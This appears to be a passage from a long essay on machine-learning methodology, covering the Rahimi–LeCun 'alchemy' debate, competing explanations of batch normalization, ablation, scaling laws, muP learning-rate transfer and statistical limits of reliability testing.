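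Another example in the speech turned out to be an ordinary software bug. Someone's training had broken after a change in how the software rounded numbers, and Rahimi had presented this as a sign of how fragile gradient descent is. A colleague then found that the new rule rounded one of Adam's settings from 0.999 to 1, an invalid value that led to divisions by zero. Rahimi and Recht accepted this explanation but kept two other cases, in which merely adding numbers in a different order had produced a very different training result.

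The *Addendum* also points out a selection effect. Practitioners adjust a network's architecture until gradient descent or Adam can train it, so the architectures in use are the ones that suit those optimizers. A faster optimizer may give worse test results on them. Adam's good record on popular architectures is therefore weaker evidence about networks in general than it seems.

### LeCun's reply

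Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, objected within days. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he called the comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong. Engineers had the telescope before a theory of optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics and the computer before computer science. He thought this was because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only when it has become important in practice. If he is right, a field that waited for explanations before building things would produce fewer explanations as well as fewer inventions.

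LeCun also thought that the demand for theory had already done serious harm. For more than ten years, most machine-learning researchers avoided neural networks, despite ample evidence that they worked, because nobody could guarantee that training would converge. They turned instead to methods that came with proofs. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you lost them somewhere else.

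LeCun accepted that the methods work and that understanding lags behind, and he said he wanted better understanding too. But he rejected the conclusion that practitioners were at fault. He did not discuss unpredictable failure or health care, and his historical examples support inventing things before anyone can explain them, but not relying on them where failure is dangerous. Steam engine boilers, for example, often exploded. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia deliberately burst small boilers to find out why, well before physicists had worked out thermodynamics.

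The historical order also varies more than his list suggests. Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge* supports him with the example of ships, which people improved for thousands of years before nineteenth-century scientists developed equations for the flow of water. But James Clerk Maxwell predicted radio waves about twenty years before Heinrich Hertz produced them, and Alan Turing described a universal computer before anyone had built an electronic one. A list of only the cases in which the artefact came first can't show how often that happens, just as a report of only the best run can't show how well a method usually performs.

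Rahimi denied that he had asked for theory first, writing in *Response to Yann LeCun* that "math for math's sake won't help." He wanted simple experiments and theorems that would let newcomers learn the subject in small pieces. He agreed that alchemical work matters because it fixes immediate problems, and he suggested that LeCun was so good at building models because he had run more experiments than almost anyone else. In effect, Rahimi was asking people with tacit skill to turn some of it into statements that others could check.

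LeCun and Rahimi disagreed less than the word "alchemy" made it seem. LeCun had attacked the idea that nobody should use a method without a theory, but Rahimi didn't hold that view. *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017), a blog post from the same week, also makes this point, though it credits LeCun with good points about the role of tricks in engineering. LeCun and Rahimi still disagreed about where effort should go. LeCun told Rahimi to work on the theory himself if he was unhappy with it, and Rahimi replied that a small group could not do it.

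Another blog post, *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, partly defends the habit that LeCun mocked. Someone who wants to understand the terrain, not just find the keys, has good reason to start where there is light and extend it. Rahimi's two-layer network was one such starting point.

### What alchemists did

Historians no longer describe alchemy as tinkering without understanding, which is what both sides meant by the word. In *Alchemy Tried in the Fire* (2002), William Newman and Lawrence Principe studied the notebooks of George Starkey, a seventeenth-century alchemist. Starkey wrote down procedures he expected to work, tried them, weighed his materials and recorded his failures. Principe has also repeated old recipes in a modern laboratory. One, for a yellow glass made from antimony, failed with pure ingredients but worked with eastern European ore, which contained a little quartz.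 Whoever wrote the recipe had a method that worked, but it depended on an impurity he didn't know about.

This makes "alchemy" a less suitable word for careless trial and error. Starkey's notebooks were better search logs than many that machine-learning teams keep. Alchemists also had theories. Many believed that metals were compounds of mercury and sulphur, so trying to turn lead into gold was reasonable. Their explanation was wrong, but careful laboratory work took a very long time to show this, partly because they used code names to conceal their results.

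The history does not affect Rahimi's four premises, since none of them depends on what alchemists did. But it suggests a more useful comparison, with a field whose methods work but whose accepted explanation of them is wrong. Machine learning may have had at least one such explanation.

### Batch normalization

Each layer of a neural network passes numbers, called activations, to the next. During training, the network processes examples in small batches. Batch normalization takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each activation over the current batch and replaces the activation's value x with

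y = γ(x − μ)/σ + β.

The network also learns γ and β during training, so it can undo the normalization where that helps. Ioffe and Szegedy introduced the method at Google in *Batch Normalization* (2015). It let one of the best image classifiers of the time reach the same accuracy in a fourteenth of the training steps.

Ioffe and Szegedy also offered an explanation for why batch normalization speeds up training. A layer learns from inputs that earlier layers produce, and those inputs change whenever training changes the earlier layers, so the layer must keep readjusting. They called this change in inputs internal covariate shift and argued that batch normalization reduces it.

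Batch normalization was one of the methods that Rahimi said nobody understood. According to the *Addendum*, he had meant to add that it "works amazingly well in practice" but left the sentence out in a moment of stage panic. The original paper explained the method's success as a reduction in "internal covariate shift". In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) complained that the paper never specified how to measure this shift, and that later papers repeated the speculation as well-known fact. *Understanding Batch Normalization* (2018) adds that an idea this vague is hard to falsify.

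In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested the 2015 explanation that batch normalization helps by keeping each layer's inputs stable. If that were right, making the inputs unstable again should remove the benefit. They added random noise after every normalization step and changed the noise's mean and spread at each training step. This made the inputs less stable than in a network without batch normalization, but the noisy network still trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalization and much better than one without it. The 2015 explanation therefore failed a severe test, at least for shifts in mean and variance.

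They then measured the shift differently, by how much a layer's gradient changed when training updated the layers before it. By this measure, batch normalization often increased the shift. In a 25-layer network without non-linear steps, the unnormalized version had almost no shift, while in the normalized version a layer's gradients before and after the update were almost unrelated. The normalized version still trained far better.

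Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalization makes the error surface smoother. The gradient on a smoother surface changes less over each step, so training can safely take larger steps. Their measurements during training seemed to support this, and they proved related results for a single added normalization layer. The study is close to what Rahimi and Recht had asked for in their speech, and Santurkar and colleagues thanked them both for comments on a draft.

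Later results also cast doubt on the new explanation. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that, with or without batch normalization, the curvature in the steepest direction tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2/η, the limit in the bowl example, and then stays there. A plot that Santurkar and colleagues had used to show greater smoothness fits this pattern. They had trained with a learning rate of 0.1, and their measure was close to 20, which is 2/0.1, for both networks. In another experiment, they had measured smoothness over a distance 30 times as long as the training steps. At the true step length, the difference between the networks disappeared.

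The 2021 experiments were small, with 5,000 images and gradients computed from all of them at once, so they don't rule out a smoothing effect in ordinary training. The measurement over long distances may explain why batch normalization tolerates larger steps. But the normalized network also trained faster when both networks used the same step size, and smoothness along the path can't explain that if the path was no smoother.

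Other explanations remain open. Batch normalization may work by stopping a few activations in the deeper layers from growing out of control. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) instead attributes the benefit to separating the length of a set of parameters from its direction. Than (2025), in *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks*, proves that each normalization layer can limit how strongly a network reacts to changes in its input, so the effect grows exponentially with the number of normalization layers. The proof covers simple networks whose activations vary widely. Potgieter, Mouton and Davel (2025), in *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations*, conclude that researchers have not reached a consensus. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still tells students that without batch normalization the later layers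 are "constantly chasing a moving target".

More than a decade of use has given very strong evidence that batch normalization works on many networks and tasks, but no settled account of why. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, training on an unusual example raises γ, which increases that example's influence on the model. This surprise lends some support to Rahimi's premise about unexplained methods, since people had used batch normalization for eleven years by then. It doesn't show that an accepted explanation would have revealed the problem earlier.

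### Replacing the part

Language models mostly use a related method, layer normalization, which takes the mean and standard deviation over the activations for a single word fragment instead of over a batch. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) challenges the long-held belief that deep networks need some kind of normalization layer. The researchers noticed that the outputs of these layers, plotted against their inputs, often form an S-shaped curve. They replaced the layers with an S-shaped function, tanh(αx), which requires no means or standard deviations and whose α is learned during training.

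Before searching for a better function, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, tested which properties it needed. They changed one property of the function at a time in an image model. Training failed with a straight line, whose output has no limit, but the model reached accuracies of 82.0% to 82.2% when they cut the line off at a maximum and minimum. Training also failed when they shifted an S-shaped curve up or down by 2. Turning the curve upside down hardly changed accuracy, while using curves that rose and then fell lowered it by one to two points.

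A designer can use these results to judge what to expect from untried functions. Chen and colleagues then searched among functions with the right properties. The best one reached 82.8%, compared with 82.3% for layer normalization, and it also did better on image generation and DNA sequences. It fitted the training data less well than normalization did, so they think its advantage is that it generalizes better to new data, but that doesn't explain why it generalizes better.

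### What removing a part can show

Researchers usually try to find out what a component contributes by ablation, which means training the model again without that component. Lipton and Steinhardt, like Lindauer and Hutter, complain that many papers change several things at once and then skip this step. Readers then assume that every change was necessary, when sometimes only one produced the gain.

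A fair ablation, like a fair comparison of optimizers, requires tuning each version separately. Potgieter and colleagues trained a 13-layer image network with and without batch normalization. The best learning rate they found was 0.001 with it, which gave 86.0% accuracy, and 0.0001 without it, which gave 79.4%. Both accuracies are averages over four seeds.

Even a fair ablation can mislead when components interact. Suppose the messages team adds two components, A and B, and accuracy rises from 75% to 83%. Either row of this table could be the full set of results.

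| Accuracy (%) | Neither | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B do the same job | 75 | 83 | 83 | 83 |
| A and B work only together | 75 | 75 | 75 | 83 |

If A and B do the same job, removing either one doesn't lower the score, and the team may conclude that neither matters. If they work only together, removing either one lowers the score by eight points, and the two contributions seem to add up to sixteen. Testing every combination solves the problem but, as in a grid search, each added component doubles the number of runs.

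Ablation also can't distinguish between explanations that all predict the same loss. Every proposed explanation of batch normalization predicts that a network will train worse without it. The noise experiment was more informative because it left batch normalization in place and interfered with the supposed cause of its success. To learn why a component works, researchers need experiments in which the proposed explanations predict different results. This is one reason Lipton and Steinhardt call ablation "neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method". It isn't necessary because researchers can also learn from studying a model's errors or testing it on altered inputs.

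### Testing in place of understanding

The word "rigour" caused much of the confusion in 2017, because some people took it as a demand for proofs. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) divides rigour into three kinds. Conceptual rigour means clear terms and assumptions. Epistemic rigour means results that others can reproduce, predictions made in advance, and explanations. Operational rigour means making systems perform reliably in use, through testing and monitoring. Batch normalization has met the operational standard far better than the other two.

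Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, claims that operational rigour in AI "substitutes for" understanding rather than growing out of it. Engineers can optimize the same score they use to measure how good a system is, so they can keep improving the system without a theory of it. Medical researchers can't improve treatments this way because trials on patients are slow and ethically constrained.

Doctors also use some drugs without knowing how they work, but medicine isn't generally called alchemy for that reason. Nguyen thinks deep learning differs from medicine because it lacks separate levels of explanation. A biologist can usually say whether a question concerns molecules, cells or whole organisms, but when a neural network behaves oddly, it is often unclear whether to look at single units, the interaction of layers, the optimizer or the training data.

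His history of the field partly supports LeCun. People could trace the reasoning of rule-based programs step by step, and classical statistical methods came with guarantees, yet deep learning overtook both. But he also says that better hardware and larger datasets were crucial to its rise, so a preference for proofs probably doesn't fully explain why researchers neglected neural networks for years.

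If the messages team tests its model on a fair sample of next month's messages, it can estimate the error rate without knowing how the model works. That estimate is verifiable knowledge, and Rahimi's fourth premise leaves open whether such knowledge is enough. Testing can't replace understanding in this way when the team can't sample the situations it cares about, because they are rare or don't exist yet. The team then needs some reason to think that the tested cases resemble the untested ones. Nguyen concedes that no generally reliable method can detect when an input is too unlike the training data. He makes an exception for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on the values people intend. For very capable systems, he argues, good test scores are not enough, and clear concepts and scientific understanding have to come first.

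### Which puzzles to explain

Researchers who want more understanding still have to decide what to study. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) argues that some popular puzzles hardly matter in practice. One is grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and only much later, suddenly, begins to do well on new ones. Grokking appears mostly in small artificial tasks. Another is double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as a network gets larger. Ordinary regularization usually removes the effect.

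Jeffares and van der Schaar illustrate the danger with a parody. They took published examples of both puzzles, rounded the networks' parameters and counted the prime numbers among them. The count closely followed test performance. This isn't evidence that prime numbers help networks learn, because a theory fitted to a few curves after the fact hasn't been tested. At the other extreme, a complete list of a network's calculations predicts everything the network will do, but it doesn't help an engineer design the next one. The two researchers want explanations that make correct predictions beyond the case that prompted them.

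One objection is that nobody can tell in advance which explanations will turn out to be useful. The reply is that a rough guess is better than none, and that researchers already make such guesses whenever they choose a topic. The proposal is to keep studying the puzzles, but to use them to test general theories. Double descent, for example, has led researchers to rethink the old rule that a model with too many parameters will do badly on new data.

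Their standard also applies to the simple experiments that Rahimi wanted. A toy network can become a puzzle that researchers study only because it is easy to study. The work on the edge of stability avoided this problem. It found that curvature in small networks tends to settle near 2/η, and other researchers had published a plot three years earlier that showed the same value for a different network trained in a different way. Some researchers now hope to build a general theory, called learning mechanics, from regularities like this one.

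## Rules that predict results before the search is run

A company can usually afford to train its largest language model only once, so its engineers choose the model's size, the amount of training text and the learning rate using rules drawn from smaller searches. Some of these rules are formulas fitted to the results of small runs. Others come from an argument about how a network behaves as it grows.

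### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, its data or its computing power. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. When text was plentiful, the loss L followed a power law in the number of parameters N:

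L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076.

A power law is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. Researchers fit it by training small models, plotting their losses and finding the line closest to the points. The exponent is the line's slope. Here, doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95, whatever the model's starting size. The other constant depends on how the software splits text into tokens, so Kaplan and colleagues say it has no fundamental meaning.

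The line can't continue forever, because it leads to a loss of zero and even a perfect model could not predict every next word. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used a formula with a floor and a separate term for D, the number of training tokens:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss of an ideal predictor. The second term is the shortfall from having a finite model, and the third is the shortfall from training it on finite data. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the five constants to more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later refitted the formula to 240 of those runs and got

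L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

We can use this to compare two much larger models from DeepMind, Gopher and Chinchilla, which had about the same computing budget.

| | Parameters | Tokens | Shortfall from size | Shortfall from data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

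The difference of 0.026 is larger than it looks. By the same formula, a model with 46 billion parameters trained on 920 billion tokens would match Gopher with half the compute.

Gopher is more than 17 times as large as any model in the fit, so this is a long extrapolation. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their own version of the prediction by training Chinchilla. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks, including a broad set of exam questions, where it scored 67.5%, more than 7 points higher. This was a severe test because, under the 2020 scaling law, the best model for Gopher's compute budget would have been larger than Gopher, with about 800 billion parameters.

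### Why the two laws disagreed

Kaplan and colleagues, and later Hoffmann and colleagues, studied how to divide a computing budget C between a larger model and more text. Kaplan's team concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73, so with ten times the computing, the model should be 5.4 times as large and trained on only 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann's team found an exponent of about 0.5, which means increasing both about 3.2 times. The Kaplan team's advice influenced the size of GPT-3 and several of its successors, most of which were trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

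To find such an exponent, researchers can train models of several sizes on a fixed budget and note which size has the lowest loss. They repeat this for other budgets and draw a line through the best sizes, each of which was found by a small search.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule for the disagreement. Kaplan's team had lowered the learning rate on the same long timetable in every run, which put short runs at a disadvantage. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues checked this explanation with more than 900 training runs on two collections of web text. They first reproduced the 2020 set-up, then corrected it in stages.

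| Set-up | Exponent, RefinedWeb text | Exponent, OpenWebText2 text |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2020 | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| Counting the last layer's computing | 0.706 | 0.699 |
| Also shortening the warmup | 0.602 | 0.603 |
| Also matching the schedule to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 |
| Constant learning rate, but optimizer settings tuned for each size | 0.497 | 0.518 |

(Kaplan's team had also started from a higher figure, 0.88, and reduced it to 0.73 with a correction for batch size.)

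The last layer turns the network's output into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out of the count understated the computing by roughly 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. Warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan's team used 3,000 warmup steps in every run, so small models had to train for longer than was efficient to finish it. The batch size was also too large for small models, which had time for only a few hundred updates. Smaller batches helped, but only after Porian and colleagues also retuned the setting that controls how much weight older gradients get in Adam's estimate of each parameter's typical gradient size.

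The schedule mattered little. Matching it to each run lowered the exponent by only 0.03, and the final set-up agreed with Hoffmann's law without decaying the learning rate. As in any ablation, the effect of each correction may depend on the order in which the researchers made the corrections.

All of these faults affected small models most, so they changed the slope of the line, and the error grew with the distance of the extrapolation. If they had shifted the best size by the same proportion at every budget, the line would have moved but kept its slope. More runs with the same faults would have produced the same wrong slope with narrower error bars.

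A short extrapolation can reveal such faults. With tuned settings, the best losses followed a smooth curve, and the loss of a 901-million-parameter model trained on about three times the largest earlier budget fell on that curve. The curves from the other set-ups extrapolated poorly. Porian and colleagues suggest that a predictable trend is a sign of good tuning.

Hoffmann's law also had a fault. One of the team's three methods, which fitted the full formula, implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, although Chinchilla had used 20. The team also gave the exponent for model size a range of 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such a narrow range would need about 600,000 training runs. The program that fitted the constants was itself an optimizer that had to be tuned, and it had stopped too early because of a poorly chosen setting, as one of the lead researchers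 later confirmed. Besiroglu and colleagues' refit gives an exponent of 0.51, with a standard error of 0.02, and about 20 tokens per parameter.

The laws also predict only average loss on text. Porian and colleagues say that predicting a model's abilities from small runs is an important open problem. No comparable law exists for rare failures.

### Holding the best learning rate still

A scaling law for loss doesn't specify which learning rate to use. The best rate for a small network is usually too high for a wider one, and we can work out why.

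A unit in a hidden layer adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight. The weights start out random, so many of the products cancel and the sum grows only with √n. The changes made by training don't cancel, because the gradient depends on the inputs and tends to move the weights in directions that push the sum the same way. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every step, so n weights together change the sum by an amount proportional to ηn. In a network 16 times as wide, the same η changes the layer's output 16 times as much.

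The maximal update parametrization, or μP, which Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced in 2021, corrects for this. For Adam, it makes the learning rate of hidden layers inversely proportional to the width. If 0.008 is the best rate in a sweep at width 256, a network of width 4,096 should use 0.0005 in its hidden layers. The embedding layer, which looks up a list of numbers for each token, keeps the rate of 0.008 because it doesn't sum over the width. μP also adjusts a few other settings. In experiments, the best base rate stays almost constant as the network widens, so a sweep on a small network can replace one that would take too much compute on a large network.

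The small sweep shows which base learning rate should be close to best in a wider network of the same design. It doesn't predict the loss that network will reach or show that the design is good.

### A rule that outlived its assumptions

μP's derivation assumes that updates stay closely aligned with a layer's inputs while the weights themselves stay almost unaligned, as random weights are. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, measured both kinds of alignment while training language models of different widths. The assumption held only briefly. Soon the weights were about as aligned with the inputs as the updates were, at every width. From then on, wide and narrow networks needed updates of the same size relative to their weights, but μP prescribes smaller ones for the wide network.

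The learning rate still transferred well, thanks to weight decay. In AdamW, the size of an update relative to the weights eventually settles at a value proportional to

√(ηλ),

where λ is the strength of the weight decay. If an engineer divides η by 16 and leaves λ alone, relative updates end up a quarter as large. If she also multiplies λ by 16, their size doesn't change. Several teams had already found by experiment that the second method transfers better, and Kosson and colleagues explain why: it cancels μP's scaling once that scaling has become wrong. They conclude that μP mainly acts as extra warmup, and that a longer ordinary warmup can largely replace it.

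*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) compared μP with a standard rule that divides the learning rate by the width in every layer. The two rules differ in four ways, and the paper tested all 16 combinations. Almost all of μP's advantage came from its faster learning rate in the embedding layer. With that change alone, the standard rule transferred about as well as μP.

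This is consistent with Kosson's result, because Kalra and Barkeshli's standard rule already divides the rate in the hidden layers. But the two studies differ over weight decay. Kalra and Barkeshli found that very stable set-ups transferred well without it, and that it couldn't make unstable ones transfer well.

The experiments also showed a limit to the rule. A slightly wrong learning rate usually mattered less in wider networks when every network trained for the same number of steps. Adding weight decay largely removed this advantage when the amount of text grew in proportion to the parameters, as Hoffmann's law recommends. A likely reason is that the derivation assumes a fixed number of steps, whereas under Hoffmann's law the number grows with the square of the width. The experiments used one collection of text, one seed per setting and models of up to about a billion parameters, so the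 limit may be different for other models.

### Fitted and derived rules

In a fitted rule, all the numbers come from the runs. In a derived rule such as μP, an argument supplies the form, here division by width, and the runs supply only the starting value. Many rules mix the two. In Hoffmann's formula, for example, algebra shows that the best division of a budget satisfies

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

If α and β are equal, the best number of tokens per parameter is the same for every compute budget. But *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) points out that their near-equality is an empirical finding. No argument shows that it has to hold.

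Some parts of a fitted rule carry over to new data or models better than others. According to *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), the advice to increase model size and data equally holds across collections of text, but the ratio of tokens to parameters varies considerably. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports exponents similar to Hoffmann's for language models that generate text by a different process, but for a given budget these need 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data and a correspondingly smaller model. A bigger change of architecture can alter the exponent too. Porian and colleagues cite an exponent of 0.35 for networks made only of fully connected layers.

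So the exponents have carried over to new settings better than the constants have, though they may not always do so. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that different experimental conditions can give different slopes, and advises treating a scaling law as a local empirical model. Fitted rules for hyperparameters can be even less stable. Porian's team and the Chinese company DeepSeek each fitted a formula for the best learning rate, and the two formulas' predictions differ by a factor of two to three.

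μP's division by width doesn't depend on any particular text, so in principle it should survive a change of data better than a fitted learning rate. It does depend on the optimizer, which is why Muon lost most of its advantage when Qiu and colleagues gave it AdamW's rule. It also depends on what changes with scale, since an argument about width says nothing about longer training.

A derivation also helps when the rule fails, because researchers can check its assumptions. Kalra and Barkeshli looked through μP's assumptions for one that no longer held and found a plausible candidate in the number of steps. A fitted line doesn't come with a list of assumptions to check. But Kosson's result shows that a derived rule can work for reasons other than those in its derivation, so it needs testing as much as a fitted rule does.

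### The case for learning mechanics

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that results like these are the beginnings of learning mechanics. It would describe training much as mechanics describes moving bodies, by predicting overall quantities such as the loss without following each parameter. They offer five lines of evidence:

1. Researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly. In networks that only multiply by matrices, like the one in Rahimi's speech, the mathematics shows that training picks up the strongest patterns in the data first.
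2. Very large networks become simpler in the limit. As width goes to infinity, a network's internal features either stay almost fixed or keep changing during training, depending on how its designers scale the output.
3. Some overall quantities obey simple laws, such as scaling laws and the tendency of curvature to settle near 2/η.
4. Theory can separate the effects of some hyperparameters, as μP does for learning rate and width.
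5. Different networks often behave alike. For example, image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

Simon and colleagues point out that Kepler, Boyle and Ohm also found their laws before anyone could explain them, which fits LeCun's claim that theory follows artefacts. One regularity in deep learning already has a partial explanation. Researchers can explain in some detail why curvature stops rising near 2/η, but not why it rises in realistic networks.

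The evidence is uneven. The first two lines of evidence concern simplified or infinite networks, and the fifth gives a reason to expect a common explanation but doesn't supply one. Scaling laws and μP have changed how people train large models, but nobody can yet explain the scaling laws' exponents, and μP works partly for reasons that its derivation missed. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners still find training methods largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little part in their daily work.

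### What would count as success

The paper drew sceptical replies on online forums in 2026. One reviewer, an AI safety researcher, thought it argued more convincingly that some theory would exist than that the theory would be broad or useful. He thought the field had so far mostly explained things people already knew. He accepted μP as an exception, but added that engineers could have found its rules by experiment or from a toy model. He also objected that learning mechanics isn't meant to show what a particular trained network has learned, which is what someone checking that network for dangerous behaviour needs to know.

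μP is a substantial exception. Kosson and colleagues list several openly documented language models that use versions of it, and they see signs of similar methods in Llama 4 and Grok-2. Engineers could perhaps have found the rule by trial and error, but the theorists found it first. A few days after his review, the critic wrote that he had been somewhat too harsh. He had read the earlier work that led to μP and now saw a research tradition that built on its own results and made predictions that experiments confirmed. He remained unconvinced by the larger claim.

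Another participant compared the field to physics before the Second World War, when no single tool could explain the sun. On this view, a theory explains only fragments until enough of it is in place. The critic replied that physicists of that time already knew what the sun was made of and where its energy came from, and that deep learning theory has no equivalent of either. Others thought the theory connected weakly to the largest models because it lacked an account of the data. Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of data is necessary but think it has to be combined with a theory of how networks learn from data.

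The two sides would accept different things as proof. Simon and colleagues want a theory that starts from first principles, makes numerical predictions that simple experiments confirm, and greatly reduces the need to tune hyperparameters. For scaling laws, their decisive test is to predict the exponents from the data, architecture and optimizer before training any models. One of their working assumptions is that real networks approximate infinite ones, which they say would be false if finite size had a general benefit that nothing else could provide.

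The critic wants a theory to explain why trained networks do well on new data, why particular architectures work and which features a network will learn. Failing that, he would accept a clearly new insight, or experimental results interesting enough to overcome his scepticism. Predicting an exponent in advance might meet this weaker demand. It would also spare engineers many of the small runs they now need to fit a line, though it would not show what any one model had learned.

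## What search results can show about reliability in use

An engineer who has to decide whether to release a system usually has no theory that predicts how it will behave, but she does have test results. Her case for releasing it goes like this:

1. The system seldom failed in tests.
2. The tests matched the operational profile, the mix of situations that the system will meet in actual use.
3. The system and its setting will stay as they were during the tests.
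4. Therefore, the system will seldom fail in use.

None of these steps mentions how the system works.

The engineer also has to say what counts as a failure. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026), a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. The messages team's model gets about one message in six wrong, so it isn't reliable if every error counts. But because staff read every message within a day, the team might tolerate most errors and count only a missed emergency as a failure.

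### The rule of three

If each use of a system fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The confidence level describes the test procedure, which would produce at least one failure 95% of the time or more if the failure rate were higher. A run without failures is therefore a severe test of the claim that the rate is below about 3/n.

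Three hundred trials without a failure can rule out a failure rate of 1% with about 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that a system fails less than once per million uses, engineers need about three million trials without a failure, which would take more than eight years at 1,000 messages a day. A single failure in n trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so they would then need about 4.7 million trials.

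The team also has to count only the trials in which the failure could occur. Suppose one message in 200 reports an emergency. A test on 1,000 messages then contains about five emergencies, and a model that catches all five might still miss up to 45% of emergencies in use. To show that it misses fewer than 1%, the team needs about 300 emergencies, which it could collect from old records instead of waiting for 60,000 new messages.

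Repeating a test doesn't create a new independent case. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates an AI agent's chance of success on one particular task from its average over many tasks. If an agent completes ten tasks 30 times each without failing, those 300 runs are good evidence about its reliability on those ten tasks but weak evidence about its reliability on a task it wasn't tested on.

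### Why testing alone can't show very high reliability

Some systems have to be far more reliable than a message sorter. For civil aircraft, a common requirement is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a calculation that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

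They asked how much testing could justify belief in such a figure. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without a failure, they derive the probability that the system will run for another t hours without failing:

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

An observer who has no prior reason to trust a system should give even odds that it will run without failure for as long again as it already has. To give even odds of a billion failure-free hours, she would need a billion failure-free hours of testing, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine. An observer who starts out confident needs less testing, but most of her final confidence then comes from her starting belief, which needs its own evidence.

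Finding and fixing faults improves reliability less and less as testing continues. In one set of test records that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units after 40 failures and 1,054 units after 130. The estimate rose less than fourfold, while total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, and those that remain rarely cause failures. A repair can also introduce a new fault.

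Testing has become much faster since then. Engineers can run thousands of copies of a program at once, and 10,000 copies would complete a billion hours in about 11 years. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that simulation allows much longer tests, but argue that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test set-up and the program that marks the results are correct. For example, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, found 15 task errors, including wrong answer keys and unsolvable tasks, in CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark of 45 tasks in which AI agents must reproduce published research from its code. They also found 20 tasks that agents could solve by a shortcut. Running the same benchmark more times would have repeated these faults.

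Littlewood and Strigini say that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and the evidence available, and they deny having set a fixed numerical one. They also suggest designing the surrounding system so that no single program has to be extremely reliable. The messages team could add a simple alarm for words such as "gas". If the model and the alarm each missed 1% of emergencies independently, together they would miss one in 10,000. But Littlewood and Strigini warn that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. For example, a message that describes a smell without naming gas might get past both the model and the alarm.

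### Fifty candidates and one clean record

The rule of three assumes that engineers chose the system before seeing the test results. A search breaks this assumption. Suppose 50 candidates each fail 1% of the time, and the team gives each one 300 fresh trials. A particular candidate gets through without a failure with probability

0.99^300 ≈ 4.9%.

The chance that at least one of the 50 does so is

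1 − (1 − 0.049)^50 ≈ 92%.

The team will probably find a candidate with no observed failures. If it applies the rule of three to that candidate, it will conclude with supposed 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, although the true rate is exactly 1%. The same selection bias that inflates a winning score makes the failure count misleadingly low here.

Retesting the winner on 300 new trials makes the inference valid. Its earlier clean record doesn't improve its chance of passing again, which is 4.9%. The team could instead correct for having 50 candidates from the start, but each candidate would then need about 690 clean trials, or 34,500 in total. Testing all 50 candidates on 300 trials each and then retesting the winner takes 15,300.

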